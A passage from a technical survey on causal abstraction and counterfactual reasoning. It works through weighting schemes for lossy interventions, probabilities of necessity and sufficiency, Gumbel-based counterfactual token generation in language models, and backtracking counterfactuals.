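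### Which averages the data can settle

The averages 0.74 and 0.26 came from a fully known low-level model. Often the analyst has only data and a causal graph, and must change the graph before estimating such averages. In the insurance example, the low-level graph is company → plan → claim, so the company affects the success of a claim only through the plan. When someone sets the high-level plan to "cheap", the company still affects which cheap plan the customer gets, which is why 0.74 and 0.26 differ. The high-level graph therefore needs an arrow straight from company to claim, because without it the company would make no difference to the claim once the plan was set. Zhu and colleagues needed a similar extra arrow in their chains of totals.

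There are three rules for adding such connections. They apply to any high-level variable X whose lost detail matters downstream, and a double-headed arrow stands for a hidden common cause:

- If Z → X → Y, add Z → Y.
- If Z ↔ X → Y, add Z ↔ Y and X ↔ Y.
- If Z ← X → Y, add Z ↔ Y.

The third rule applies when two later parts of a network both read S. Both depend on whether S = 1 came about as (1,0) or as (0,1), so they can stay correlated even after someone fixes S, as if they shared a hidden cause. The analyst applies the rules to causes before effects, so that each new connection can trigger others.

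*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* uses this enlarged graph to determine when a causal question about the low-level system is identifiable, meaning that the evidence and assumptions fix a single answer. The question is identifiable through the abstraction exactly when the matching high-level question is identifiable, by the usual methods, from the enlarged graph and the coarse data. Applying this criterion doesn't require the detailed graph or the detailed data.

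In the insurance example, the company now influences both the plan and the claim, so the standard remedy is to compute the success rate of cheap plans within each company and average these rates, weighted by each company's share of customers. If company A has 70 percent of the customers, the average is 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.596. If both companies had the same number of customers, it would be 0.5.

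However, extra connections can make some questions unanswerable. The second rule adds a hidden common cause of X and Y, and when X also affects Y directly, observational data can't in general separate the two influences. This matters most when experiments are impossible, but they are usually possible on a network whose activations a researcher can edit.

### The image experiments

Xia and Bareinboim tested the extra arrow on pictures of handwritten digits. Each picture was red or blue, and light or dark. Odd digits were red and even digits blue, each with probability 0.9. Blue digits were light with probability 0.7, and red ones with probability 0.3. Each picture had a label for whether it was red, which was wrong 10 percent of the time. The high-level model kept the digit and the label but reduced the whole picture to one bit, light or dark. The task was to estimate how often the label would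 be "red" if someone made the picture light, given that the digit was 0.

Under these settings, about 4.5 percent of light zeros are red, so the correct probability of the label "red" for a light zero is about 14 percent. An analyst who ignores the digit would assume that 30 percent of light pictures are red and get 34 percent.

The researchers trained three neural causal models, which are neural networks that learn the functions of a structural causal model with a given graph. The first learned from the full pictures, and its error fell as the amount of data grew. The second used only light or dark and had the extra arrow from digit to label. Its error also fell with more data and stayed lower than the first model's, presumably because the problem was much smaller. The third model lacked the arrow and did not learn the right answer with any amount of data. It could not have, because its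 graph implies that the digit makes no difference once someone has set the shade. The comparison covers ten trials, with results plotted as curves, so it supports the ranking better than any exact size of improvement.

A second experiment used the soft intervention to generate pictures. Here each digit had its own colour with probability 0.9 (zeros were red, fives cyan), because digit and colour shared a hidden cause. The models had to produce three kinds of picture:

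- zeros as they ordinarily occur, which are mostly red
- zeros after an intervention on the digit, which come in all colours
- pictures that were originally fives, as they would have looked had the digit been 0, which are mostly cyan zeros

An ordinary conditional image generator succeeded only on the first. An earlier causal method did reasonably well on all three with 16 numbers to describe each picture, but failed with a single bit. The new method, projected sampling, produced recognisable digits in the right colours for all three from a single bit.

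It does so by filling in what the bit leaves out. If a picture needs 100 bits and the representation keeps 10, the earlier method reconstructs the picture from those 10 and produces a blurry image. Projected sampling draws the other 90 from their distribution given the 10. In another test, with representations of 1 to 256 bits, the earlier method's pictures improved gradually as the representations got larger, while projected sampling produced clear pictures even at the smallest sizes.

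The evidence is mostly visual, since the researchers show the pictures rather than score them. A clear picture may still be the wrong one, because the 90 sampled bits are typical of pictures that share the other 10 but needn't match the picture that the 10 came from. Similarly, sampling a realisation of do(S=1) gives a change that could have happened, but this isn't enough to tell us what happened on a particular run.

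### Choosing the weights

In the insurance example, with 70 percent of customers at company A, the success rate for "give this customer a cheap plan" depends on the weights as follows:

| Weights on the cheap plans | Customer of A | Customer of B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| How often customers overall have each plan | 0.596 | 0.596 |
| How often the company's own customers have each plan | 0.74 | 0.26 |
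| None (the range over plans) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

All four rows are correct calculations, but they answer different questions.

**Equal weights** suit questions about what a system can do, as opposed to what it usually does. Researchers who study causal emergence, the idea that coarse variables can have more causal influence than the fine ones beneath them, need a standard intervention that they can apply at every scale. Chen (2025), in *A Law of Emergence*, uses the maximum-entropy intervention. Among all the distributions over low-level states that meet the high-level constraint, it picks the one with the highest Shannon entropy,

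$$H(p)=-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

which is the most spread-out one. Chen's argument is that this adds no arbitrary correlations at the low level, so the results reflect the system and not the experimenter's habits. In a simulated magnet on a 64 × 64 grid, Chen finds that such interventions convey the most information about the next state when the coarse variables are averages over blocks 16 sites wide: 1.46 bits, against 0.03 for single sites and 1.08 for blocks 32 wide.

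The maximum-entropy intervention depends on the constraint. If S must equal exactly 1, maximum entropy means equal weights, and P(Y=1) in the toy network is 0.75. Chen's main theorem uses a looser constraint. It assumes that the intervention draws the components of a block independently and fixes only their mean. In the toy network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are then independent fair coin flips, so all four pairs are equally likely, S is 1 only on average, and P(Y=1) is 0.625.

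Xia and Bareinboim object that equal weights look wrong when one realisation is far more common than another. Equal weights also depend on how we count realisations. If both companies split plan 2 into two plans with different names and identical terms, there would be three cheap plans, and the equal-weight answer would drop from 0.5 to about 0.37 even though nothing had changed for any customer. The problem is worse for activations because they are continuous, and weights that are uniform over a continuous quantity aren't uniform over its logarithm.

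We can use **ordinary frequencies** as the weights to answer a more practical question: what happens when S becomes 1 in the way it usually does? Zhu and colleagues call this a natural intervention, and for the toy network it gives the 0.6 from earlier. These weights don't change when somebody renames a plan but, as with any natural intervention, they depend on the population. They also give the same figure for customers of both companies, as the second row of the table shows, although anyone who knows which company a customer uses can make a much better prediction.

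**Frequencies given the upstream variables** fix that, and are the weights that a projected abstraction uses. They suit a question about a particular kind of case, such as do(S=1) on prompts about geography. Deciding what to condition on is difficult. In a variant of the insurance example, the data contain each customer's hospital instead of their insurer. Customers choose a hospital that their insurer covers, so the hospital carries the same information. But the hospital doesn't cause the choice of plan, so a rule that conditions only on recorded causes leaves it out and gives the same answer for both hospitals. The further term for hidden common causes is meant to correct this.

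Neural networks have the opposite problem, because we can condition on too much. In a deterministic network, the complete prompt fixes every activation, so the pair $(h_1, h_2)$ has only one possible value. If that value doesn't have S = 1, the frequency of (1,0) among cases with S = 1 is zero divided by zero. These weights therefore only make sense if we describe the upstream conditions coarsely enough to leave some variation, and the theory has no rule for how coarsely to describe them.

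A similar method uses the value the variable would have had without the intervention. If a customer was going to get plan 2, "give this customer a cheap plan" means plan 2. Xia and Bareinboim reject this option, partly because people usually can't observe that value and relying on it introduces new confounding. This objection mostly disappears for a neural network, since a researcher can run the model without the edit. Their other objection still holds, which is that the method doesn't specify which cheap plan to give a customer who was going to get the expensive one. This is the typical case, because interventions usually set a variable to a value it didn't already have.

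Using either kind of frequency also assumes that the intervention imitates normal operation. A tool that changes a model's activations may not. If it always adds the same vector, the changes it makes may be rare or absent in ordinary runs. The weights should then be based on how the tool works, as in the case of the heater with a fan, and one realisation may get all the weight.

**Bounds** can be computed without weights. If the choice between plans doesn't depend on anything else that affects the claim, the success rate of a cheap plan lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If it may, the range is slightly wider, because someone who could foresee which claims would succeed under which plan could choose plans so that the rate falls to the probability that a claim succeeds under both, or rises to the probability that it succeeds under at least one. These are 0.09 and 0.91 if success under one plan is independent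 of success under the other. Xia and Bareinboim think it unlikely that anyone asking about cheap plans has such extremes in mind, and a range that wide is little help to a customer.

The range can still show the direction of an effect. In the toy network, do(S=1) gives Y = 1 with a probability between 0.5 and 1, and do(S=0) never gives Y = 1, so raising S from 0 to 1 makes Y = 1 more likely however the low-level changes are weighted. In the cholesterol example, the starting risk lies inside the range, so the range doesn't show whether the intervention raises or lowers the risk.

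## The probability that a component caused an observed output

Suppose someone sets S to 1 in the toy network and then sees Y = 1. The output is evidence about the realisation, because (1,0) always gives Y = 1 and (0,1) gives it only half the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each realisation weight by the probability of the observed output under that realisation, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

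$$w(r\mid y)=\frac{w(r)\,P(Y=y\mid do(r))}{\sum_{r'}w(r')\,P(Y=y\mid do(r'))}$$

With equal weights, the probability of (1,0) rises from 1/2 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it rises from 0.2 to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3. Since $h_1$ produces the output only under (1,0), these are also the probabilities that $h_1$ caused the output. Two analysts using these different weights would therefore disagree about whether $h_1$ probably caused the output, even though the network, the high-level intervention and the output are the same.

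In general, a weight of w on (1,0) becomes 2w/(1 + w), which exceeds one half whenever w exceeds 1/3. If the analyst doesn't choose a weight, the answer can be anything from 0 to 1, whereas in the forward question P(Y=1) had to lie between 0.5 and 1 whatever the weights.

The output is also evidence about $h_3$, so the full update covers intervention histories:

| $(h_1,h_2,h_3)$ | Equal weights: before | After Y = 1 | Weights 0.2 and 0.8: before | After Y = 1 |
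|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.1 | 1/6 |
| (1,0,1) | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.1 | 1/6 |
| (0,1,0) | 1/4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| (0,1,1) | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.4 | 2/3 |

Observing the output makes the realisation and $h_3$ dependent, although they were independent before. If we then learn from a log that $h_3$ was 0, the realisation must have been (1,0).

More outputs can settle the disagreement if the same realisation produced them all, as when a "less formal" control always makes the same edit. A single Y = 0 rules out (1,0). If five runs with independent values of $h_3$ all give Y = 1, the probability of (1,0) is 97 percent for the analyst who began with equal weights and 89 percent for the one who began at 0.2. If the tool instead selects a realisation separately on each run, many outputs show how often it uses each one. A long-run rate of 0.6 for Y = 1 implies a weight of 0.2 for (1,0), but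 the probability that $h_1$ caused any particular Y = 1 remains 1/3.

### From "what happened" to "what made the difference"

Knowing that a component was active isn't always enough to call it a cause. If someone sets S to 2 and $h_3$ happens to be 1, then $h_1$ is active but Y would have been 1 without it, a case of overdetermination. The standard procedure for checking is the one that turned Y = 6.5 into 3.5 in the earlier numerical example. After do(S=1) and Y = 1, it goes as follows:

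1. **Abduction** updates the unknowns, which gives the "after" columns of the table.
2. **Action** sets $h_1$ to 0 in each history and keeps $h_2$ and $h_3$ as they were.
3. **Prediction** runs the altered network. The first two histories now give Y = 0, while (0,1,1) still gives Y = 1.

With equal weights, the probability that Y would have been 0 without $h_1$ is 2/3. Skipping abduction, by making a fresh do(S=1) edit and then forcing $h_1$ to 0, gives a probability of 0.75, which includes runs where Y would have been 0 anyway. The gap is wider with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, where the fresh run gives 0.6 and the correct counterfactual answer is 1/3.

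The action step breaks the mechanism that normally sets $h_1$, whereas a backtracking counterfactual leaves every mechanism alone and changes earlier conditions instead.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define two quantities for a cause X and an outcome Y that each either occur (1) or don't (0). Let $Y_x$ be the value that Y would have if X were set to x. The probability of necessity is

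$$PN=P(Y_{0}=0\mid X=1,\,Y=1)$$

In words, given that the cause and the outcome both occurred, it is the probability that the outcome would have been absent without the cause. The probability of sufficiency concerns cases where neither occurred, and asks how probable it is that the cause would have produced the outcome:

$$PS=P(Y_{1}=1\mid X=0,\,Y=0)$$

A court deciding whether a drug harmed a patient needs the first, while a regulator worried about exposing healthy people to the drug needs the second.

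If the cause is the change from S = 0 to S = 1, the probability of necessity is 1 for any realisation weights, because do(S=0) never gives Y = 1. So someone who sees Y = 1 after do(S=1) can be certain that the high-level change was necessary for the output but still not know which component caused that output. The probability of sufficiency, however, depends on the weights and is 0.75 when they are equal.

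Those answers come from known functions. Often an analyst has only rates. Suppose that Y = 1 in 75 percent of runs with a component on and 25 percent with it off, and that nothing confounds the comparison. Call these rates $p_1$ and $p_0$. Tian and Pearl prove that

$$\frac{\max(0,\;p_1-p_0)}{p_1}\;\le\;PN\;\le\;\frac{\min(p_1,\;1-p_0)}{p_1}$$

The lower bound here is 0.5/0.75 = 2/3 and the upper bound is 0.75/0.75 = 1.

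Two networks can have the same rates of Y = 1 with a component on and off, but differ in the probability that the component caused an observed Y = 1. Let U be a hidden variable that takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often. In both networks, Y = 1 for U = 1, 2 or 3 when the component is on. In the first, Y = 1 only for U = 1 when it is off, so the component was needed for Y = 1 in two of those three cases. In the second, Y = 1 only for U = 4 when it is off, so the component was needed in all three. Both networks have rates of 75 percent with the component on and 25 percent with it off, so no experiment that only compares groups of runs can distinguish them.

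Oddly, switching on the component in the second network prevents the output when U = 4. Monotonicity is the assumption that the cause never prevents the outcome. Under this assumption, PN equals its lower bound, here 2/3. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, consider the assumption perhaps too strong. Their example is a trial where 30 percent of people recover from a headache with aspirin and 12 percent without it. If Ann took aspirin and recovered, the probability that the aspirin caused her recovery is between 0.6 and 1, or exactly 0.6 with monotonicity. The trial data could refute monotonicity by showing that aspirin lowered the recovery rate, but they can't confirm it, because nobody observes the same headache both with and without aspirin.

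When the cause raises the rate of the outcome, the lower bound on the probability of necessity (PN) is $1 - 1/RR$, where $RR = p_1/p_0$ is the relative risk. Courts have used a relative risk above 2 as proof that causation is more probable than not, which is valid if nothing confounds the comparison. A relative risk below 2 doesn't prove that causation is improbable, because the bounds may still allow a PN well above one half.

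### Narrowing the range

The general method for computing these bounds is a linear programme that finds the smallest and largest PN among all joint distributions of $Y_0$ and $Y_1$ that fit the data. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses incomplete knowledge of the causal graph to rule out some of those distributions. Dawid and colleagues show how much different kinds of evidence can narrow the bounds.

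Knowing the rates for each **type of case** can raise the lower bound on PN. Suppose that 36 percent of patients recover with treatment and 18 percent without, which puts PN between 0.5 and 1. The patients come in two equally common types. Treatment raises the recovery rate from 12 to 60 percent in the first type and lowers it from 24 to 12 percent in the second. For a patient of the first type, PN is at least 0.8. If the patient's type is unknown, the lower bound still rises to 0.67. For a network, the types could be kinds of prompt.

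An intermediate step can lower the upper bound. Suppose aspirin affects recovery only through a mediator, which is on in 25 percent of people with aspirin and 2.5 percent without. Recovery has probability 0.9 when the mediator is on and 0.1 when it is off. The recovery rates are again 30 and 12 percent, but aspirin can now be responsible for recovery in at most 22.75 percent of people. This maximum is the sum of 0.25 × 0.9, for people in whom aspirin switches the mediator on and the mediator causes recovery, and 0.025 × 0.1, for people in whom aspirin switches off a mediator that would have prevented recovery. Dividing by 0.3, the recovery rate with aspirin, gives an upper bound of 0.76 instead of 1.

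Data on ordinary behaviour can complement an experiment. Suppose that, outside the trial, 12 percent of all people skip aspirin and recover. The trial shows that only 12 percent of all people would recover without aspirin, so these must be the same people who skipped it and recovered. Nobody who took aspirin would therefore have recovered without it, and PN is 1. This inference holds only if the trial and the outside data describe the same population. For a network, researchers can similarly combine runs where a component switches on by itself with runs where they force it off.

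When a cause can act through a mediator, we can also ask how much of its effect took that route. *Mediation Analysis for Probabilities of Causation* (Kawakami and Tian, 2025) splits the probability that the outcome would occur with the cause and not without it into a direct and an indirect part. A case counts as indirect if the outcome would still occur with the cause removed but the mediator set to the value it would have had with the cause. Otherwise, it counts as direct. The two parts can't be negative and always add up to the whole, so it is meaningful to speak of the share that went through the mediator. In the Dallas example, this could separate the route through Texas from the shortcut. But if the outcome needs both the cause and the mediator, and the mediator copies the cause, restoring the mediator alone doesn't bring back the outcome. The whole effect then counts as direct, even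 though the mediator was indispensable.

### Several candidate causes

With many components, an analyst wants one number for each, given whatever evidence is available. Posterior causal effects, which Lu and others introduced in 2023, provide this. Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Probability of Root Cause*, restate the total version for a candidate $X_k$ and evidence e as

$$E\big(Y_{X_k=1}-Y_{X_k=0}\mid e\big)$$

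If the evidence includes $X_k$ = 1 and Y = 1, this is the probability of necessity given everything else known about the case. In the toy network with equal weights, given do(S=1) and Y = 1, it is 2/3 for $h_1$, 1/3 for $h_2$ and 1/3 for $h_3$. These sum to more than 1 because $h_2$ and $h_3$ were both necessary in the history (0,1,1). For this reason, Dawid and colleagues warn against speaking of "the cause" of an outcome as if the candidates were mutually exclusive.

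#### When the whole record is available

In *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records*, Zhou and Sun (2026) consider an analyst who knows the value of every variable in a particular case, but knows the mechanisms only as probabilities. They study the difference between the observed outcome and the outcome expected, given that record, if some earlier variables had been different. They assume that the causal graph is known and that each variable has its own independent noise.

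In one example, X affects M, M affects Y, and all three were observed to be 1. M is 1 with probability 0.6 when X is 1 and 0.3 when X is 0. Y is 1 with probability 0.8 when M is 1 and 0.2 when M is 0. Of the cases where X and M were both 1, at most half (0.3/0.6) would still have had M = 1 if X had been 0. Of the cases where M and Y were both 1, at most a quarter (0.2/0.8) would still have had Y = 1 if M had been 0. The probability that Y would still have been 1 if X had been 0 is therefore at most 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, and could be 0. This puts the probability that X was necessary for Y = 1 between 0.375 and 1. Without data on M, the lower bound would be about 0.32.

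The range remains wide even with a complete record, so narrowing it still requires assumptions. In a second example, with five variables, Zhou and Sun obtain a range of 0.200 to 1.000. Assuming monotonicity for both the mediators and the outcome narrows it to 0.200 to 0.452.

A complete record keeps the mechanisms independent, so the analyst can bound each one separately and combine the results. This fails when only the output is known, as it did for the realisation and $h_3$ in the toy network. The assumption of independent noise is also doubtful for a coarse model of a neural network, because whatever the model leaves out depends on the same prompt and can affect several of the model's variables at once.

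#### Root causes

Ranking causes by their posterior causal effects favours those close to the outcome. Lu and colleagues prove that, given no confounding and independence between mechanisms, an earlier cause can't have a larger effect in absolute size than a later one if all its paths to the outcome pass through the later one. They therefore require a root cause to meet two conditions: changing it must change the outcome in the particular case, and no other variable may influence the outcome through it. They aim to find the probability, given the evidence, that a candidate meets both.

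They illustrate this with a patient who has an unhealthy diet, heart disease and high blood pressure. On a graph where diet affects heart disease and heart disease affects blood pressure, four kinds of patient fit this observation. In the first kind, diet is the root cause. In the second, the root cause is heart disease, which the patient would have had on any diet. In the other two, changing the diet or preventing the heart disease would not have lowered the blood pressure.

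If we assume monotonicity in Zhou and Sun's chain, M depended on X with probability 0.5, and Y depended on M with probability 0.75. The posterior causal effect is then 0.75 for M and 0.375 for X, so M looks twice as important. But M is the root cause only if Y depended on M and M didn't depend on X, which has probability 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. X is the root cause with the same probability, and neither is with probability 0.25. Someone who wants to block the output can use the posterior causal effect and act on M, but finding where the output originated requires the root-cause probabilities.

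One also cannot find the root cause by going back one cause at a time. Lu and colleagues give the example $X_2 = 1 - X_1$ and $Y = X_1$ OR $X_2$. Changing $X_1$ changes $X_2$, and changing $X_2$ can change Y, but changing $X_1$ never changes Y, because $X_2$ changes with it and Y stays at 1.

#### Causes that work together

*Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether two causes jointly produced an outcome. Its example is a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. A person either would or would not get cancer under each of the four combinations of exposures, which gives 16 possible patterns. The pattern in which cancer occurs only with both exposures is called synergy. The goal is to find the probability of each pattern, given that the worker had both exposures and developed cancer.

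They assume that neither exposure ever prevents cancer, which leaves six patterns, and that nothing unmeasured confounds the exposures and the disease. They add a modelling assumption and data on a second outcome, because the first two assumptions don't determine the probabilities. They estimate that synergy accounts for 71.01 percent of lung cancers among people with both exposures. In the toy network, $h_2$ and $h_3$ produce Y = 1 by synergy in the history (0,1,1), which has probability 1/3 with equal weights and 2/3 with weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

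### What a rerun settles

Most of these methods are needed because a researcher can't observe the same person both with and without aspirin. Rerunning a deterministic network, however, reveals both $Y_1$ and $Y_0$. For a single run with a known input and known activations, the probability of necessity is then either 0 or 1. Over a set of prompts, the researcher can count how often the component made the difference instead of bounding it, and could therefore tell which of the two networks with rates of 75 and 25 percent was in use. The researcher can also check monotonicity on each prompt rather than assume it.

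The rerun settles a counterfactual only when the alternative is fully specified. Dawid and colleagues note that if Ann had not taken two aspirins, she might have taken three, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head. The same problem arises with high-level variables. Suppose the complete record shows that someone set S to 2 in the toy network, $h_3$ was 0, and Y was 1. If S had been 1 instead, Y would still have been 1 under the realisation (1,0), but not under (0,1). The record doesn't determine which realisation would have occurred, so the analyst again needs realisation weights, this time for a change that nobody made.

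### When the model samples its output

When a language model samples its tokens, rerunning it with an edit shows exactly how the edit changes the token probabilities. Whether the edit would have changed the chosen token also depends on how the random draws in the two runs are related. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* stresses that two causal models can give the same probabilities under every intervention and still give different answers about whether the token would have changed.

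Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the model picked B. An edit rules out A and leaves the ratio of B to C unchanged, which raises the probability of B to about 0.57 and of C to about 0.43. Would the output have changed?

| How the draws correspond | Probability that B would have changed |
|---|---|
| Same Gumbel noise added to each token's score | 0 |
| Same point on a line divided among A, B and C in that order | 0.32 |
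| Fresh draws | 0.43 |

With Gumbel noise, B scored higher than C in the original run and still does. The second method, inverse transform sampling, draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains it. Removing A's segment moves the boundary between B and C from 0.7 to 0.57, so draws between those values switch from B to C. This switch depends on the order of the vocabulary, which is unrelated to what the model computed. All three methods give the same probabilities for any run taken alone, and the Tian-Pearl bounds, which assume nothing about the correspondence, range from 0 to 1.

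The Gumbel method is counterfactually stable, which means the choice never switches to a token whose probability rose by a smaller factor than the original token's. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* adopts the method for this reason, but acknowledges that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application. The method also skews attributions because, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* points out, this kind of counterfactual always raises the probability of the observed token. In the earlier example, where an intervention cut the probability of token A from 0.6 to 0.3, matched draws gave a probability of 0.5 that A would have been lost, compared with 0.7 for a fresh draw. The Tian-Pearl range is 0.5 to 1, so the Gumbel answer is the lowest that the probabilities allow.

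The choice of sampler affects how close a regenerated text stays to the original. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* collected answers to 2,000 user prompts, replaced one token in each answer, and regenerated the rest twice, once with the original random draws and once with fresh ones. Reusing the original draws kept the new text closer to the old for both Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. When the test was repeated on the Llama model with inverse transform sampling, reusing the draws still kept the text closer than fresh draws did, but less close than with Gumbel noise. Reusing the random seed isn't enough to match the draws, because the regenerated text starts from an input of a different length, so the researchers' program saves the state of the random number generator at every token.

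If nobody saved the draws, abduction has to reconstruct them. The method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* first samples a plausible winning total for each observed token, then samples lower totals for all the other tokens. Subtracting the model's original scores leaves noise that would have produced the observed text. Running the altered model with this noise gives one possible counterfactual, because many noise values fit the same text.

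They applied this to GPT2-XL and MEMIT, an editing technique that alters a few of the network's parameters to change a single fact. The edit moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the museum in Paris and generated what the edited model would have written. The Louvre was in Rome in 54.6 percent of these counterfactual sentences and still in Paris in the other 45.4 percent. Since matched draws favour the original token, fresh sampling would probably have produced Rome more often.

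The edit also changed details unrelated to location. Between one original sentence and its counterfactual, the founder of the Louvre changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the date from 1308 to 1108. Each generated token becomes part of the input for the next, so one changed word can alter everything after it. The claim that an internal change caused "the output" is therefore much vaguer than the claim that it caused the word "Rome".

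## Working back from an output to earlier internal states

The probability of necessity measures how likely it is that the output depended on one candidate cause. An investigator can also start from the output and reconstruct earlier states. Backtracking counterfactuals describe what would have had to be different earlier for the output to be different, while cause repertoires describe which earlier states are likely given the actual output.

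### Backtracking counterfactuals

Philosophers have long discussed counterfactuals that change earlier conditions and leave every mechanism unchanged. In *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) offer what they believe is the first general version for structural causal models.

Their main example has three variables:

$$X:=U_X,\qquad Y:=X+U_Y,\qquad Z:=X+Y+U_Z$$

Someone observes X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. The noise must then have been $U_X$ = 1, $U_Y$ = 1 and $U_Z$ = −1. What would X and Z have been if Y had been 3?

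An interventional counterfactual replaces the equation for Y with the constant 3 and keeps the noise. X is still 1, and Z is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

A backtracking counterfactual keeps the equation for Y, so X and $U_Y$ must now add up to 3. If $U_Y$ alone had been different, X would still be 1 and Z would be 3, as with the intervention. If X had been 2 instead, Z would be 4. If both had been 1.5, Z would be 3.5. Infinitely many other combinations also add up to 3.

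To choose among them, the analyst supplies a backtracking conditional, written $P_B(\mathbf{u}^*\mid\mathbf{u})$. For each actual background **u**, it gives a probability to every alternative background **u**\*, usually a higher one to alternatives that are close to **u**. The calculation then has three steps:

1. **Cross-world abduction.** Start with the joint distribution $P(\mathbf{u})\,P_B(\mathbf{u}^*\mid\mathbf{u})$ over pairs of backgrounds. Keep only the pairs in which **u** produces what actually happened and **u**\* produces the hypothetical result.
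2. **Marginalisation.** Sum over the actual backgrounds, which leaves a distribution over the alternative ones.
3. **Prediction.** Run the unchanged equations on the alternative backgrounds.

In the example, von Kügelgen and colleagues use a normal distribution centred on the actual noise. Let r be the variance it gives to $U_X$ divided by the variance it gives to $U_Y$, so that a large r means $U_X$ changes more readily. The average answers are

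$$X^*=1+\frac{r}{1+r},\qquad Z^*=3+\frac{r}{1+r}$$

With r = 1 they are 1.5 and 3.5. As r shrinks towards 0, they approach the interventional answers of 1 and 3, and as r grows they approach 2 and 4.

In a language model with no sampler noise, the mechanisms are the network's fixed computations and the background is the prompt, so a backtracking alternative is always a different prompt. In the Dallas experiment, Lindsey and colleagues forced the California features on while the prompt still named Dallas. Replacing Dallas with Oakland in the prompt is a backtracking way to get "Sacramento", and it activates the California features along with everything that normally accompanies them. But it also affects the shortcut that bypasses the Texas features, so it can't show how much those features contributed.

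More generally, backtracking can make one effect of a shared cause look like a cause of another. *Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) describes a factory where a stop signal halts production lines A and B. Suppose both lines have stopped. Under backtracking, if line A had kept running, line B would have too, because line A would have kept running only if there had been no signal. But an intervention that restarts line A leaves the signal on and line B stopped.

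Now suppose that the signal stops only line A, which in turn stops line B. The answer under backtracking is still yes, but the answer under intervention is now yes too. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two models which produce the same values from the same background conditions always give the same backtracking answers, even if their causal arrows differ. So if two components always switch on together, backtracking can't show whether one causes the other to switch on. Von Kügelgen and colleagues recommend backtracking for diagnosis, as a supplement to interventions and not a replacement.

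### Learned mechanisms

In realistic models, the three steps involve sums and distributions that are too hard to compute. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) makes the problem manageable by assuming that each mechanism is invertible, so that the observed values determine the noise exactly. The method trains a separate generative network for each mechanism, recovers the noise, and searches for the smallest change to it that makes the hypothetical condition true. A second version samples many possible answers instead of returning one.

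They tried this on pictures of handwritten digits in which thicker strokes tend to be brighter, because thickness affects brightness. When they asked what a picture would have looked like if it had been brighter, their method made the strokes thicker too. The interventional method changed only the brightness and produced pictures unlike any in the data. When they asked about greater thickness instead, the two methods agreed, because thickness's only cause in the model is its own noise.

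Using photographs of celebrities, the researchers asked how an elderly woman would have looked with a beard, allowing only a few noise terms to change. The method changed her gender but not her age. It also made her balder, because baldness depends on age and gender in the causal graph. A comparison method that measured change directly in the attributes left baldness unchanged. This difference depends on the graph, which the researchers supplied rather than learned.

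### When several backgrounds fit the observation

Many mechanisms aren't invertible. If X := U² and X is 4, then U was either 2 or −2. The toy network isn't invertible either, since five of its eight states give Y = 1. Liu and colleagues address this case with optimal transport, a mathematical theory of the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another.

Let μ be the distribution over the backgrounds that fit the observation. Their first method, OT-CF, looks for a distribution q over alternative backgrounds that solves

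$$\min_{q}\;W_2^2(\mu,q)$$

Every background in q must produce the hypothetical result under the unchanged mechanisms. The quantity $W_2^2$ is the smallest average squared distance that probability must move to turn μ into q. Liu and colleagues prove that moving each possible background to its nearest permitted alternative is optimal. In the example above, if X had been 9, the background 2 would move to 3 and −2 would move to −3, each keeping its probability.

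The alternative noise terms in the result may depend on each other, although structural causal models often assume independent noise. The second method, IOT-CF, therefore also requires independence, which can change the answer. In one example, OT-CF divides the probability equally between two outcomes, while IOT-CF gives only one. A simpler case shows how this can happen. If two independent noise terms must always add up to 3, neither can vary.

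Liu and colleagues tested the methods on synthetic models with known equations. Requiring independence sometimes meant changing the noise much more. In a model with six variables and polynomial equations, OT-CF moved the noise by 0.29 on their distance measure, while a solver that exactly enforced both the hypothetical result and independence moved it by 0.71. They also checked whether the unchanged mechanisms could have produced the outcomes of ordinary interventional counterfactuals. In three models, the share of probability on outcomes the mechanisms could have produced was 100, 88 and 0 percent.

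These methods are still far from working on systems as large as a language model. If each of $d$ equations has two solutions, $2^d$ backgrounds can fit a complete observation. Liu and colleagues leave larger systems as an open problem.

### Does the closeness measure decide the answer?

The obvious objection to backtracking is that the answer can depend on how the analyst defines closeness. In the three-variable example, changing r moves Z anywhere between 3 and 4. Liu and colleagues changed only the scale of a Gaussian backtracking conditional, by a factor of 100. The distance between actual and alternative backgrounds fell from 2.57 to 0.15 in one model and from 2.21 to 0.07 in another. The spread of the outcomes also changed.

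Von Kügelgen and colleagues accept that different choices can give different answers, but argue that interventional counterfactuals also rest on an extreme, implicit choice, which is to always break a mechanism and never change the background. They also propose some reasonable requirements, such as that the most probable alternative to a background should be that background itself, and that each alternative noise term should depend only on that term's actual value.

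Kladny and colleagues reply that the choice of distance measure sometimes doesn't matter. If the hypothetical change concerns a variable with no causes except its own noise, only that noise has to change, whatever the measure. Their digit experiment confirmed this for thickness, but when they deliberately reversed the arrow between thickness and brightness, the answers depended on the measure. The reply is correct but covers only variables at the start of the causal graph, so it doesn't apply to a model's output, which is at the end.

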